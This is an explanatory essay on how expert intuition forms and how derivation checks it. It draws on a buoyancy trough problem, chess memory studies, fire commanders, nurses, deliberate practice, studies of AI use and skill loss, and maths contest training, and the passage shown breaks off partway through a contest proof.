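# Expert intuition: how it is built from examples and how it is checked against derivation

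## What is expert intuition, and how does it differ from a derivation?

Expert intuition is a fast answer that comes from recognising something learned, without conscious steps. Chess masters have it about board positions, and experienced nurses have it about sick infants. A derivation is an explicit chain of steps from stated premises to an answer, and each step can be inspected. Scientists use both, often within the same minute, and a small problem about a water trough illustrates both.

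### The trough problem

Mark Eichenlaub, a physics teacher who trains high-school students for contests, gives this problem in a long message, *How to develop scientific intuition* (2018). A trough of water lies on a table with just under half of its length beyond the edge. It balances, but a small push down on the overhanging end would tip it. Someone floats a boat in the end above the table, and the trough stays where it is. Then they slowly push the boat until it floats over the overhang. Does the trough tip?

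It does not. Eichenlaub had that answer within about a second of understanding the question, without conscious effort, but he became certain only after thinking it through. He traces the answer to one rule he already knew, that a floating object spreads its weight evenly over the bottom of its container. If so, the boat's position makes no difference.

Someone who doesn't know the rule can still derive the answer. Suppose the trough has vertical walls and a flat bottom 2 m long and 0.2 m wide, and the boat has a mass of 2 kg.

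1. The boat floats at rest, so the water pushes it up with a force equal to its weight, 2 kg × 9.81 m/s² = 19.6 N.
2. By Archimedes' principle, which Penn State's *Fluid Mechanics Lesson 03D* sets out for any body in a fluid, this upward push equals the weight of the water that the boat displaces. The boat therefore displaces 2 kg of water, or 2 litres.
3. The bottom has an area of 0.4 m². Two litres over that area raise the surface by 0.002 m³ ÷ 0.4 m² = 0.005 m, or 5 mm.
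4. In a liquid at rest the pressure at depth *h* is *p* = *p*₀ + *ρgh*, where *p*₀ is the pressure at the surface and *ρ* the density of the liquid, and it is the same at all points on one level (the lecture notes *14-2 Fluids at Rest* give both facts). An extra 5 mm adds 1000 × 9.81 × 0.005 ≈ 49 Pa everywhere on the bottom, under the boat and at the opposite end alike.
5. Over 0.4 m², 49 Pa amounts to 19.6 N, the whole weight of the boat. An even load acts as though it sat at the midpoint of the trough, and the midpoint is over the table.

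The position of the boat appears in none of these lines, and that is the proof that moving it changes nothing.

A brick behaves differently. Suppose the water is 10 cm deep, which makes 40 kg of it, the trough weighs almost nothing, and its midpoint is 1 cm inside the table edge. The water then holds the trough down with a turning effect of about 3.9 N·m. A 2 kg brick with a volume of 1 litre lies on the bottom, 0.9 m beyond the edge. It displaces 1 litre of water, so the water carries half its weight and spreads that half evenly. The other half, 9.8 N, presses on the spot where the brick lies and tips the trough, because its turning effect is 8.8 N·m the other way.

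There is also a shorter argument for the boat. A reader of Eichenlaub's *How to develop scientific intuition* on the web forum LessWrong suggested imagining the boat replaced by the water that would exactly fill the hollow it makes. That water weighs the same as the boat, and the swap leaves a trough of still, level water, which balanced to begin with.

Eichenlaub thinks he picked up his rule from a classic puzzle about a person in a boat on a lake who throws a rock overboard. The lake's level falls because the rock displaces its weight in water when it is in the boat, but only its volume when it is on the lake bed. The University of Illinois' *Archimedes Principle and Cannonballs* (2007) explains this for a cannonball. The brick above would displace 2 litres from inside a boat and 1 litre on the bottom. Eichenlaub had solved the puzzle differently, by asking where on the lake bed the rock's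 weight presses, and this left him with the rule about floating bodies. He suggests that a physicist who knew just as much but had solved the lake puzzle by comparing volumes might well find the trough problem hard.

### Intuition as recognition

The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon explained answers like Eichenlaub's in general terms. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines an expert cook in Singapore whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She tells them, and adds that she has no systematic rules, only experience. Simon thought this remark already stated the theory of how she knows. The situation provides a cue, a feature that triggers a stored pattern or rule. The cue gives her access to information in memory, and that information is the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. People recognise a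 friend's face in the same way, though they cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out.

Simon also showed how a machine could do this. His models use if-then rules called productions, in which the "then" part fires when the "if" part matches the situation. When a doctor notices symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, which then triggers what the doctor knows about treatment. For the trough, where the cue is floating, the "if" part might be "a body floats at rest, and the question is where its weight presses", and the "then" part "spread the weight evenly over the bottom". Eichenlaub describes physical intuition similarly, as perhaps a thousand little rules and a sense of when to use each.

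The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached intuition from opposite sides, Kahneman through experiments on faulty judgment and Klein through field studies of skilled firefighters. Yet both endorse Simon's definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), partly because it makes intuition less mysterious. By that definition, a nurse who sees that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same thing in principle as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

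Not everyone defines intuition this way. *Exploring intuition and its role in managerial decision making* (2007) makes feeling part of the definition, describing intuitions as "affectively charged judgments". *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, by the philosopher William D'Alessandro and the mathematics educator Irma Stevens, instead defines mature intuition as a capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference. D'Alessandro and Stevens doubt that any one feeling marks it, since some intuitions arrive as flashes of insight and others feel like blind guesses. Simon's definition is more useful for asking when to trust an intuition because it doesn't assume accuracy, and a cue can call up the wrong rule as smoothly as the right one.

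Finding out takes feedback, which is information about whether a judgment was right, received after making it. Eichenlaub got his by working through the trough problem consciously. Students can get theirs from a lecture demonstration. Stony Brook University's *Buoyancy* describes one that recreates the lake puzzle in a fish tank with a plastic boat and a lead "rock", and it recommends having the class vote on the outcome first. A student who has voted that the level rises cannot easily decide afterwards that he knew the right answer all along.

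Feedback on many answers also lets us measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Someone who gives a hundred quick answers with 80 per cent confidence is well calibrated if about eighty of them are correct. Eichenlaub was "reasonably confident" after one second and he was right, but a single success cannot show whether his confidence is generally well placed. Introspection cannot show this either. According to Kahneman and Klein, a correct intuition feels no different from one produced by a poor rule of thumb, and people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, even when that information is weak.

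### Folk belief and the philosophers' faculty

People who have never studied physics have quick answers too. Anyone who has sat on a see-saw knows that a weight presses down where it is. This belief gives the right answer for the brick but wrongly implies that the boat will tip the trough. *Student Conceptual Difficulties in Hydrodynamics* (2017), a study based on written exams and interviews, reports another common belief. Many physics students held that the pressure at a point comes only from the column of liquid directly above it. If that were true, the pressure would be lower beneath the hull, where the water is shallower. Since these students had been taught physics, the belief can persist despite a good deal of teaching.

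Folk beliefs also come from experience, so the boundary between them and expert intuition is not sharp. D'Alessandro and Stevens point out that naive intuitions are often reasonable interpretations of what people have repeatedly encountered. A child who has multiplied only by whole numbers has good reason to think that multiplication makes things bigger. Experts differ in the cases they remember. Those cases include exceptions to the everyday rule (multiplying by a half, floating instead of resting on the bottom), and someone has worked out or tested the answers.

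Philosophers have also used "intuition" to mean a supposed faculty for grasping mathematical objects or truths directly. D'Alessandro and Stevens find versions of this idea in Kant, Husserl and Gödel. *A spaceship with a thruster*, an article on the motion of the centre of mass, quotes a related dictionary definition of intuition as knowing "without the use of rational processes". For physics, it proposes a more modest definition, a bank of standard problems to match new ones against.

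If intuition were a faculty for seeing physical truth, it should work on any simple problem, familiar or not, whereas intuition built from remembered cases should fail when a problem resembles none of them. Singh (2016), in *When physical intuition fails*, gave twenty physics professors an unfamiliar problem of introductory difficulty. A wheel spinning about its axle drops onto a floor, slips for a while and then rolls, and the professors had to work out how its final speed depends on the friction between wheel and floor. None of them had an intuition that led to the answer. Five reasoned that more friction would waste more energy and leave the wheel slower. Another five reasoned that less friction would do this, because the wheel would slip for longer.

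A derivation settles it in a few lines. Let the wheel have mass *m*, radius *r*, moment of inertia *I* (its resistance to changes of spin) and initial spin *ω*₀, and let *μ* be the coefficient of friction. Friction pushes the wheel forward with force *μmg*, so after time *t* its speed is *v* = *μgt*. The same force slows the spin to *ω* = *ω*₀ − *μmgrt*/*I*. Slipping ends when *v* = *rω*, and solving for the speed at that moment gives

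*v* = *rω*₀ / (1 + *mr*²/*I*).

The friction has cancelled out. More of it means a stronger push for a shorter time, and the two effects balance exactly.

Singh also asked five of the professors whether, when a bullet lodges in a block, the final speed depends on how long the bullet takes to stop. All five correctly said no, because momentum is conserved whatever the stopping time. The two problems are close analogues, but only the familiar one produced a quick, correct answer. That fits recognition much better than a general power of insight into physics. But the study was small, and the professors were thinking on the spot while Singh took notes instead of recording them. It also didn't test the grasp of mathematical truths, which is what philosophers mostly had in mind.

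### Why each can check the other

Expert intuition is a way of generalising from past cases with known answers. Its answer to a new case is good insofar as that case resembles the past ones in the respects that matter. A derivation is step-by-step reasoning from premises. It needs no earlier case of the same kind, and its answer is good if the premises hold and every step is valid.

Intuition and derivation are hard to separate in a working physicist's thinking. Eichenlaub and Redish (2018), in *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving*, argue that experts understand equations partly through intuition, and that this intuition itself includes mathematics. The trough example shows both kinds of mixing. Eichenlaub's rule began as the conclusion of an argument about a lake, while the numbered derivation depends on choices that its premises don't determine,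 such as leaving out the water's push on the two end walls (the pushes are equal and opposite, so they cancel). The distinction is about whether past cases or inspectable steps support an answer, and much less about the thinking that produced it.

Intuition and derivation have different support, so they typically go wrong in different ways. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom D'Alessandro and Stevens quote, called intuition the instrument of invention and logic the instrument of demonstration. On this view derivation checks intuition and not the reverse, which is often the case. Kahneman and Klein describe the psychologist Shane Frederick's work on a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" for the ball comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs five cents. This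 check takes seconds, but many people do not make it. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective universities.

But intuition can also catch a bad derivation. *Beyond deficit-based models of learners' cognition* (2010) describes an engineering student, Jim, who concluded from an equation that water pressure is lower at greater depth. He knew that divers feel more pressure as they go deeper, which was evidence that his equation was wrong, but he used the equation to dismiss that evidence. When asked what people who hadn't studied physics would say, he replied that they would call the pressure greater at 7 metres than at 5, but objected that they were "not factoring in the negative sign of h".

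Jim had trouble with a sign, but a derivation can also go wrong when every step is correct. Eichenlaub and Redish describe an example from a textbook solution manual. The problem was to find the volume that water evaporated from a sweating athlete would occupy. The solution followed the stages of modelling, drawing, solving and assessing, and gave the volume of an ideal gas with the right number of molecules. Real vapour drifts off and mixes with the air, so the answer doesn't describe anything that happens. Picturing the athlete might reveal this problem, but rereading the algebra would not.

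An intuitive answer is more likely to be right if a separate derivation agrees with it. Suppose a person's intuition and derivations are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so when they agree, the answer is right about 99 per cent of the time. In the remaining 18 per cent of cases they disagree, and the person knows there is a mistake to look for. If the two always failed on the same questions, agreement would add nothing and the figure would stay at 90 per cent. Someone who expects a particular answer and stops checking the algebra as soon as it appears risks repeating the intuition's mistakes in the derivation.

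The mathematician and educator Seymour Papert thought that when intuition conflicts with a derivation that turns out to be sound, people should debug the intuition, as a programmer would a faulty program, rather than give up on it and trust only equations. *What does it mean to "make sense" of physics?* (2020) discusses his example of a student who knows that a spinning gyroscope stays upright and wants to know why he intuitively expected it to fall.

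One of Eichenlaub's readers on LessWrong did this with the rule about floating bodies. When a rock has just gone under and is still sinking, the lake's level has already fallen. But the rock touches only water, so the rule seems to imply that its weight is spread evenly, as if it were still in the boat, and that the lake should stay at its old level. Another reader pointed out that the water around a sinking rock is not in equilibrium, so the pressure need not be the same all along the bottom. Step 4 of the derivation states this condition with the words "in a liquid at rest". The first reader had remembered the rule without the condition, and admitted that they did not always check for it when using intuition.

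## What do experts learn from many examples?

Eichenlaub's rule about floating bodies came from a single puzzle about a lake. An expert has a great many such pieces of knowledge, and psychologists first tried to describe and count them in chess. Chess suits this work because ratings measure players' strength, and an experimenter can show players a position, hide it and measure how much they remember.

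### Chunks on a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no gross difference between masters and weaker players in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered, though masters perhaps considered fewer. Masters looked at good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

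De Groot found a clearer difference in a memory test. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds or less, then asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares. Scores dropped sharply below master level.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with three people: a master, a good amateur (Class A in the American ratings) and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then set up what they remembered on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. For endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, the scores were about eight, seven and four. When Chase and Simon arranged the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master's advantage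 disappeared.

Chase and Simon thought the master remembered more because he saw groups of pieces where the beginner saw single ones, not simply because he had a better memory. They called such a group a chunk, a familiar pattern that a person stores and recalls as one unit. If short-term memory has room for about five units, someone who remembers 20 pieces must be storing about four in each.

Chase and Simon filmed the players' hands to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The players tended to place pieces in quick bursts, and the experimenters treated a pause of two seconds or more as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a burst were related (for example, one defended the other or stood next to it) much more often than pieces on either side of a pause. The players also copied positions that stayed in view, and they placed pieces in similar bursts after a single glance.

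The master got 16 pieces right, well short of the 23 or 24 in de Groot's study. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable", and that he could not get the sense of a board in the middle of an exchange. Some of the games came from players below master strength. When Chase and Simon gave him nine calmer positions from master games, he got 81 per cent of the pieces right, against 49 for the amateur and 33 for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine games within a second, but he scored 83 per cent on those and 79 on the others, so remembering the particular game hardly helped. He mostly relied on knowledge of patterns that were smaller than a game and appeared in many games.

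### How many patterns, and how specific?

Textbooks made the result on random boards famous, but it came from a study of only three players. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest group remembered more than the weakest in all but the original study. The advantage is small, at roughly one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo rating scale, compared with about five on real positions. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points out of eleven against them.

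Chunking theory predicts that experts will keep a small advantage on scrambled boards, because such boards contain a few familiar pairs or triples by accident, and people who know more patterns will notice more of them. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) looks for the same effect outside chess, using shuffled lines of computer code, scrambled musical notes and unstructured bridge hands. Experts did better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. Across the 28 samples with usable figures, skill and recall correlated at 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. Skill therefore accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in recall, or about 8 per cent after the correction.

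The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without breaking it into features. His view doesn't explain why experts keep an advantage on boards with randomly placed pieces, where there is no whole to grasp. There is still good evidence that masters recognize larger structures in positions from real games.

Chess masters are usually estimated to have stored 50,000 patterns, though Kahneman and Klein give a range of 50,000 to 100,000. The estimate began as an order-of-magnitude guess, about the size of an educated person's vocabulary. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought it was much too high. He argued that the number would halve if one chunk could stand for a pattern in either colour, and would shrink again if the same chunk could apply anywhere on the board.

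Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, gave a reason to doubt this. A white pawn on d2 defends a white bishop on e3, and on an otherwise empty board the bishop controls nine squares. If both pieces are moved three files to the right and four ranks up, the pawn still defends the bishop, but the bishop is now at the edge and controls only one square. A player who stored only "pawn defends bishop" would miss this important difference.

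Researchers used mirrored chess positions to test whether players remember only the relations between pieces or also the squares they stand on. Swapping left and right on a chessboard preserves every attack and defence and, castling aside, doesn't change who is winning. Someone who remembered only relations between pieces should therefore find the mirrored board as easy to recall as the original. A computer program that had learned groups of pieces on particular squares recalled 65 per cent of an ordinary position and 53 per cent of a mirrored one. Human players also remembered mirrored positions less well, which suggests that much of what they had learned was tied to particular squares.

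The original theory also could not explain a result in *Templates in Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996). Players saw up to five boards in a row for five seconds each, and the experts remembered more than a handful of small chunks could hold. Gobet and Simon proposed that patterns that recur very often grow into templates. A template for a common opening fixes the places of perhaps a dozen pieces and leaves slots for the ones that vary. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, whereas learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds.

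Gobet and Simon tested this in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* with 20 players and CHREST, a simulation that learns from thousands of positions in masters' games. Masters who saw a real position for one second remembered about as much of it as experts, the next group down, did after ten. The simulation behaved similarly, though it did slightly worse than the human masters. With its slots switched off, its recall after ten seconds fell from 84 to about 65 per cent.

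The evidence supports no estimate more precise than "tens or hundreds of thousands" for the number of chunks a chess master stores. Gobet and Simon used 300,000 chunks to simulate a master in their CHREST model because that number roughly reproduced masters' scores. They had no independent measure of what a human master stores. The familiar figure of 50,000 also depends on a model. Early measurements of chunk size were partly an artefact of the method. A hand holds only about half a dozen pieces, so a player rebuilding a large group on a wooden board had to stop to pick up more, and the experimenters sometimes mistook that pause for the end of a chunk.

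Playing a position well takes more than remembering it. In the theory, each pattern also brings to mind a move that has often been good in similar positions and that the player once had to work out slowly. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved under 5 per cent. They also cite a comparison of ratings in speed chess, where players have about five seconds a move, with ratings in ordinary chess, where they have about three minutes. The two ratings share 81 per cent of their variance, so fast play puts people in nearly the same order as slow play. But this would also happen if strong players calculated faster. Everyone, including grandmasters, plays worse with less time, so recognition does not replace calculation.

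### Fire commanders and nurses

Unlike a chess player, a commander at a fire can't see the whole situation or know all the rules that govern it, and has to act within minutes. Klein and two colleagues studied how such commanders choose and found that they usually considered only one option. The researchers had expected them to narrow the decision to two options and compare those. Kahneman and Klein describe how the commanders decided as a procedure, which Klein named recognition-primed decision.

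1. The commander recognises the kind of fire from the cues, and a plausible action comes to mind with it: take a hose down the inside stairs.
2. They run the action forward in imagination. The crew reaches the top of the stairs, and the heat comes up the stairwell to meet them.
3. If the imagined action works, they order it. If it has a fault that they can repair, they amend it, here by first opening a vent on the far side of the cellar.
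4. If they cannot easily repair it, perhaps because the floor above the cellar may give way, they drop it and imagine the next most plausible action.

The commander takes the first action that passes the check, without asking whether it is the best. Only the first step is intuition in the sense of recognition, since the second is deliberate, if rough, reasoning. De Groot had seen chess players do something similar when they followed a promising move deeper and deeper.

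Much of the evidence for the model comes from asking experts about their decisions, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people often cannot accurately explain their decisions. Experiments give some support to one part of the model. In a chess study that Gobet and Chassy describe, the first move a player thought of was usually good enough, and researchers later found the same with handball players. Considering one option at a time, as the model describes, would be a bad strategy if first options were generally poor.

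Experts may find much of this knowledge hard to put into words. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. The researchers then asked them what they had noticed at each point in particular incidents. This yielded a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who reasoned from general medical training might have misread them.

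A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned the cues into a course for new staff. This is the best-known example of breaking an intuition into cues that can be taught. But the nurses were interviewed about memorable incidents, which leaves out false alarms. Measuring their accuracy would also require counting every time a nurse suspected an infection in a baby who was well.

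A list of cues that helps beginners can make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment on skin diseases in which doctors saw a photograph, a list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Every item on the list was accurate, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Junior doctors diagnosed more accurately when they read the list first, while experienced family doctors and dermatologists did worse with it. The experienced doctors had presumably learned where to look and what to ignore, and the list drew their attention back to irrelevant features.

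### The pieces of physical intuition

Knowing what to ignore matters in physics too. In 1981 the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems from a textbook by how they would solve them, without solving any. The undergraduates grouped the problems by the objects in them, such as inclined planes or springs, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy.

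Three small problems show why this helps. A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope 1.25 m high. How fast is it going at the bottom? A pendulum bob swings down from rest through a height of 1.25 m. How fast is it going at its lowest point? The pictures differ, but in both cases the lost height turns into speed, so ½*mv*² = *mgh* and *v* = √(2*gh*), about 5 m/s. The third problem is to find how long the block takes to reach the bottom. The picture is the same as in the first problem, but conservation of energy alone doesn't give the time, which depends on the acceleration along the slope, *g* sin *θ*. For a 30° slope, that is 4.9 m/s² over a length of 2.5 m, so the block takes about one second. Someone who groups problems by their pictures will pair the first with the third and choose the wrong method.

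The study was small, and sorting problems is not the same as solving them, but it does show that the patterns experts recognise need not be visible. A chess player can see a chunk, which is a set of pieces on squares, whereas a physicist has to infer from the picture that "height turns into speed". Recognising such patterns makes experts fast on familiar problems. Gobet and Chassy report that physicists who think aloud over routine problems reach the answer in seconds and work forward from what the problem gives, while novices work back from what it asks for.

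Eichenlaub's thousand little rules are a finer-grained version of this picture. Learning the cue that triggers a rule is separate from learning the rule. His example from outside physics is a principle of probability called conservation of expected evidence. It says that before you see the evidence, the average of the beliefs you might end up with must equal your current belief. If there is an even chance that a test will raise your confidence from 50 to 70 per cent, the other result must lower it to 30. Many people can follow this on paper, but Eichenlaub has in mind someone who notices a violation halfway through an argument without looking for one.

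Triggers are hard to teach by instruction. Eichenlaub thinks it is dangerous to give students rules such as "always check the dimensions of your answer", because they learn to follow the rule. Most of the mental work is noticing when the check would help, and students who wait for a prompt don't practice that.

Andrea diSessa, a researcher in physics education, called the smallest pieces of intuitive knowledge "phenomenological primitives", meaning simple templates that people draw from everyday experience and don't think to explain further. One of them is that nearer means more. It leads people to expect, correctly, that a loudspeaker sounds louder from close by. It may also lead them to think that summer is hot because the Earth is then nearer the Sun, which is false (the Earth is closest in early January). Nothing in the template shows where it stops working. In diSessa's account, learning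 physics is more about learning when each primitive applies than about discarding primitives.

His student Bruce Sherin studied how people connect such ideas to equations. He proposed that they learn to pair intuitive ideas with patterns of symbols that express them. For example, they pair the idea of two influences in balance with an equals sign between two terms, and the idea of a whole made of parts with a sum. The first line of the trough derivation, which sets the water's upward push equal to the boat's weight, is an example of balance. A physicist writes it down without feeling that they have begun a derivation. Eichenlaub admires this work but thinks researchers still know little about how people build new pieces.

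If intuition consists of pieces like these, most of it should be of little use elsewhere. Eichenlaub says he has used his own rule on two problems about floating things and, as far as he knows, on nothing else. Other pieces apply more widely. He has used Newton's second law hundreds of times, across all of mechanics, to show that two forces on a resting object are equal. The habit of regrouping objects while solving a problem, such as considering the rock alone and then the rock with the boat and the water, is useful throughout physics. But someone preparing for contests also needs the narrow rules, and training them is the main aim of his course.

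Larrick and Feiler call the lack of transfer between fields one of the main findings of research on expertise, and observe that skill at escaping checkmate has nothing to do with skill at detecting fraud. Experts have gaps even within their own field. Chess textbooks treat king and queen against king and rook as an elementary win and cover it in a few pages. Gobet and Chassy report that when a researcher compared grandmasters' play in this ending with a database of perfect play, he found that they took on average four times as many moves as they needed and often would have failed to win.

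### How much practice, and of what kind?

Expertise is commonly said to take ten years or 10,000 hours. This goes back to Simon and Chase's estimate for chess, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson found similar figures in other fields. Larrick and Feiler point out that the numbers vary widely, and that some chess experts needed only about 3,000 hours. They also note that researchers got these numbers by adding up the hours of people who had succeeded. People with little talent tend to stop early, so the figure describes how long gifted people take, not what would happen to an average person who put in the time.

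Additional hours of experience also eventually stop improving skill on their own. Most adults have driven for thousands of hours and are competent, but few are still improving, and their experience hasn't prepared them to race. Ericsson argued that improvement requires deliberate practice, which is attentive work on a specific task chosen because it is beyond the person's current ability. A doctor who sees only simple cases for ten years gets little of this practice.

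Researchers dispute how much of the difference in performance between people practice explains. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies that had measured both. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people in games, a fifth in music and sport, 4 or 5 per cent in education and 1 per cent in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of these studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice, such as playing in competitions or attending classes. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed only the studies that he thought did meet it, and the share rose to 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after a correction for unreliable measurement.

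The larger figure depends heavily on that correction and on Ericsson's judgment of what to keep. But the smaller ones are easy to misread, because they describe differences among people who had nearly all practised. If every violinist in a study has played for 10,000 hours, practice explains none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. In the professions, where many people never find out which of their judgments were wrong, the tiny share may partly reflect how hard it is to measure performance, or even to define practice.

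Experiments that control the practice avoid some of these problems. The psychologist Philip Kellman has developed perceptual learning modules, in which a learner classifies a long series of short examples with little or no explanation, is told immediately whether each answer was right, and rarely sees the same example twice. In an early version for pilots, which Kellman and Mary Kaiser described in 1994, learners saw a panel of flight instruments in each trial and had to say what the aircraft was doing. After less than two hours, people who had never flown read the panels as accurately as experienced pilots had before using the module, and faster. They still could not fly an aircraft, but they had acquired one component of the skill. Pilots usually acquire it slowly because a real flight offers few distinct situations per hour and no immediate feedback.

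Medical educators have used the same approach for X-rays. In *How Much Practice Is Enough?* (2011), Martin Pusic, Martin Pecaric and Kathy Boutis had medical trainees judge whether each of 234 radiographs of children's ankles was normal, with feedback after each one. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of cases at first, then more slowly. A teacher can use this learning curve to see when further cases no longer improve accuracy enough to justify the time. The curve differs between trainees, so a fixed number of cases will be too few for some.

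The mix of examples matters as well as their number. In a later experiment, Pusic's group varied the share of abnormal films in the practice set. Trainees who had practised on more abnormal films missed fewer injuries, but they also more often called healthy ankles abnormal. They had learned what a fracture looks like and, without anyone telling them, how often to expect one. Trainees who practise on a set in which half the ankles are broken therefore learn to expect too many fractures for a clinic where most ankles are intact.

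### When AI does the practice

All these accounts assume that the learner does the recognising. Software can now do part of this recognising in medicine, programming and schoolwork, and researchers have begun to measure how using it affects people's own skill.

The most discussed study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. With about 1,400 examinations, the plausible range for the drop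 ran from under 2 percentage points to more than 10.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this would be the loss of an established skill. But the study did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI. The patients before and after were different, and a change in workload or in who got an unaided examination could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of cases. Doctors may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but lost the habit of searching for one, and the habit would probably be easier to restore than the ability.

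In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the code. All then took a quiz without it. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

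That debugging gap fits the other evidence on examples. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out what each one meant, so they saw more cases with feedback. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more skilled to begin with. The quiz came right after one short session, so it doesn't measure the effects of months of such work.

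*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared different kinds of help. Nearly a thousand students in a Turkish high school practised mathematics over several lessons with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold answers, or only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in the exam that followed, taken without AI, its users scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised from books. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and avoided most of this harm, but its users did only about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

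## How do competition and research mathematicians acquire and use intuition?

Students who train for mathematics olympiads, which consist of a few hard problems that require proofs, stay stuck on a problem, often for an hour or more, before they look at a solution. The Turkish students who had the ordinary chatbot, by contrast, could get an answer whenever they wanted one.

### Training for contests

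In *Math Contest FAQs*, Evan Chen says that beginners in contest math mostly need exposure, and he cites a proverb from the board game Go about losing your first fifty games as quickly as possible. He recommends that students then work on problems just above their current ability, spending at least an hour on each and longer if they keep finding something new. When they stop making progress, they read the solution. Chen warns that they will often finish reading it and wonder how anyone was supposed to think of that, and he says this feeling never goes away.

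A solution gives students a new rule, but they also need to learn the cue, meaning what in the problem should have made them think of that rule. Chen (2014), in *What leads to success at math contests*, lists "do lots of problems" as both his first and last piece of advice. In between, he tells students to understand the motivation behind the solutions they read, which seems to be much the same as learning the cue.

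Chen dates the change in himself to 2013, when he took the AIME, an American qualifying exam. For the first time, he could look at a problem and basically know within a minute or two how to do it. That left him plenty of time for the arithmetic, and he made far fewer careless errors than in the previous two years.

He also tells students to keep a journal of the main idea of each problem they solve, and illustrates why with fifteen numbers, each labelled A, B or C. The list looks random when the labels are jumbled, but sorting by label shows that the A numbers are squares, the B numbers are multiples of 11 and the C numbers are cubes. Chen expects that a student who can look back over many problems at once will similarly start to notice what they share.

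The goal of a problem is often a poor guide to which other problems it resembles. People ask Chen which strategies suit collinearity problems, where the task is to prove that three points lie on one line. He finds this about as useful as asking for advice on problems with "ABC" in them. The undergraduates who sorted physics problems by their inclined planes and springs were using the same kind of superficial cue.

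Chen presents all this only as his experience as a coach. He thinks nobody knows a study method that reliably produces success at the top American contests, and he cites no experiment comparing an hour of struggling with a problem to ten minutes. Nearly all strong contestants have done many problems, but so have many people who never became strong.

### Guessing from small cases

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the graders never see the working. One problem of a familiar type is to count the orders in which you can write the numbers 1 to 10 so that each number after the first differs by 1 from some number already written.

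There is one order for the number 1 alone, two for 1 and 2, and four for 1 to 3: 123, 213, 231 and 321. Listing the orders for 1 to 4 takes about a minute and gives eight. The count seems to double each time, which would make it 512 for ten numbers. A contestant who answers 512 gets full credit without knowing why the count doubles, but would get none if the pattern later broke down, as some that start 1, 2, 4, 8 do.

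In an olympiad the same work would be worth nothing. The informal scale in Chen (2020), in *How To Write Proofs*, runs from 0 to 7, and special cases score 0 however many pages they fill. The contestant needs something like this:

1. The numbers written so far always form an unbroken run, such as 4, 5, 6. A single number is a run. Each new number differs by 1 from a number in the run and isn't in it already, so it must go on one end.
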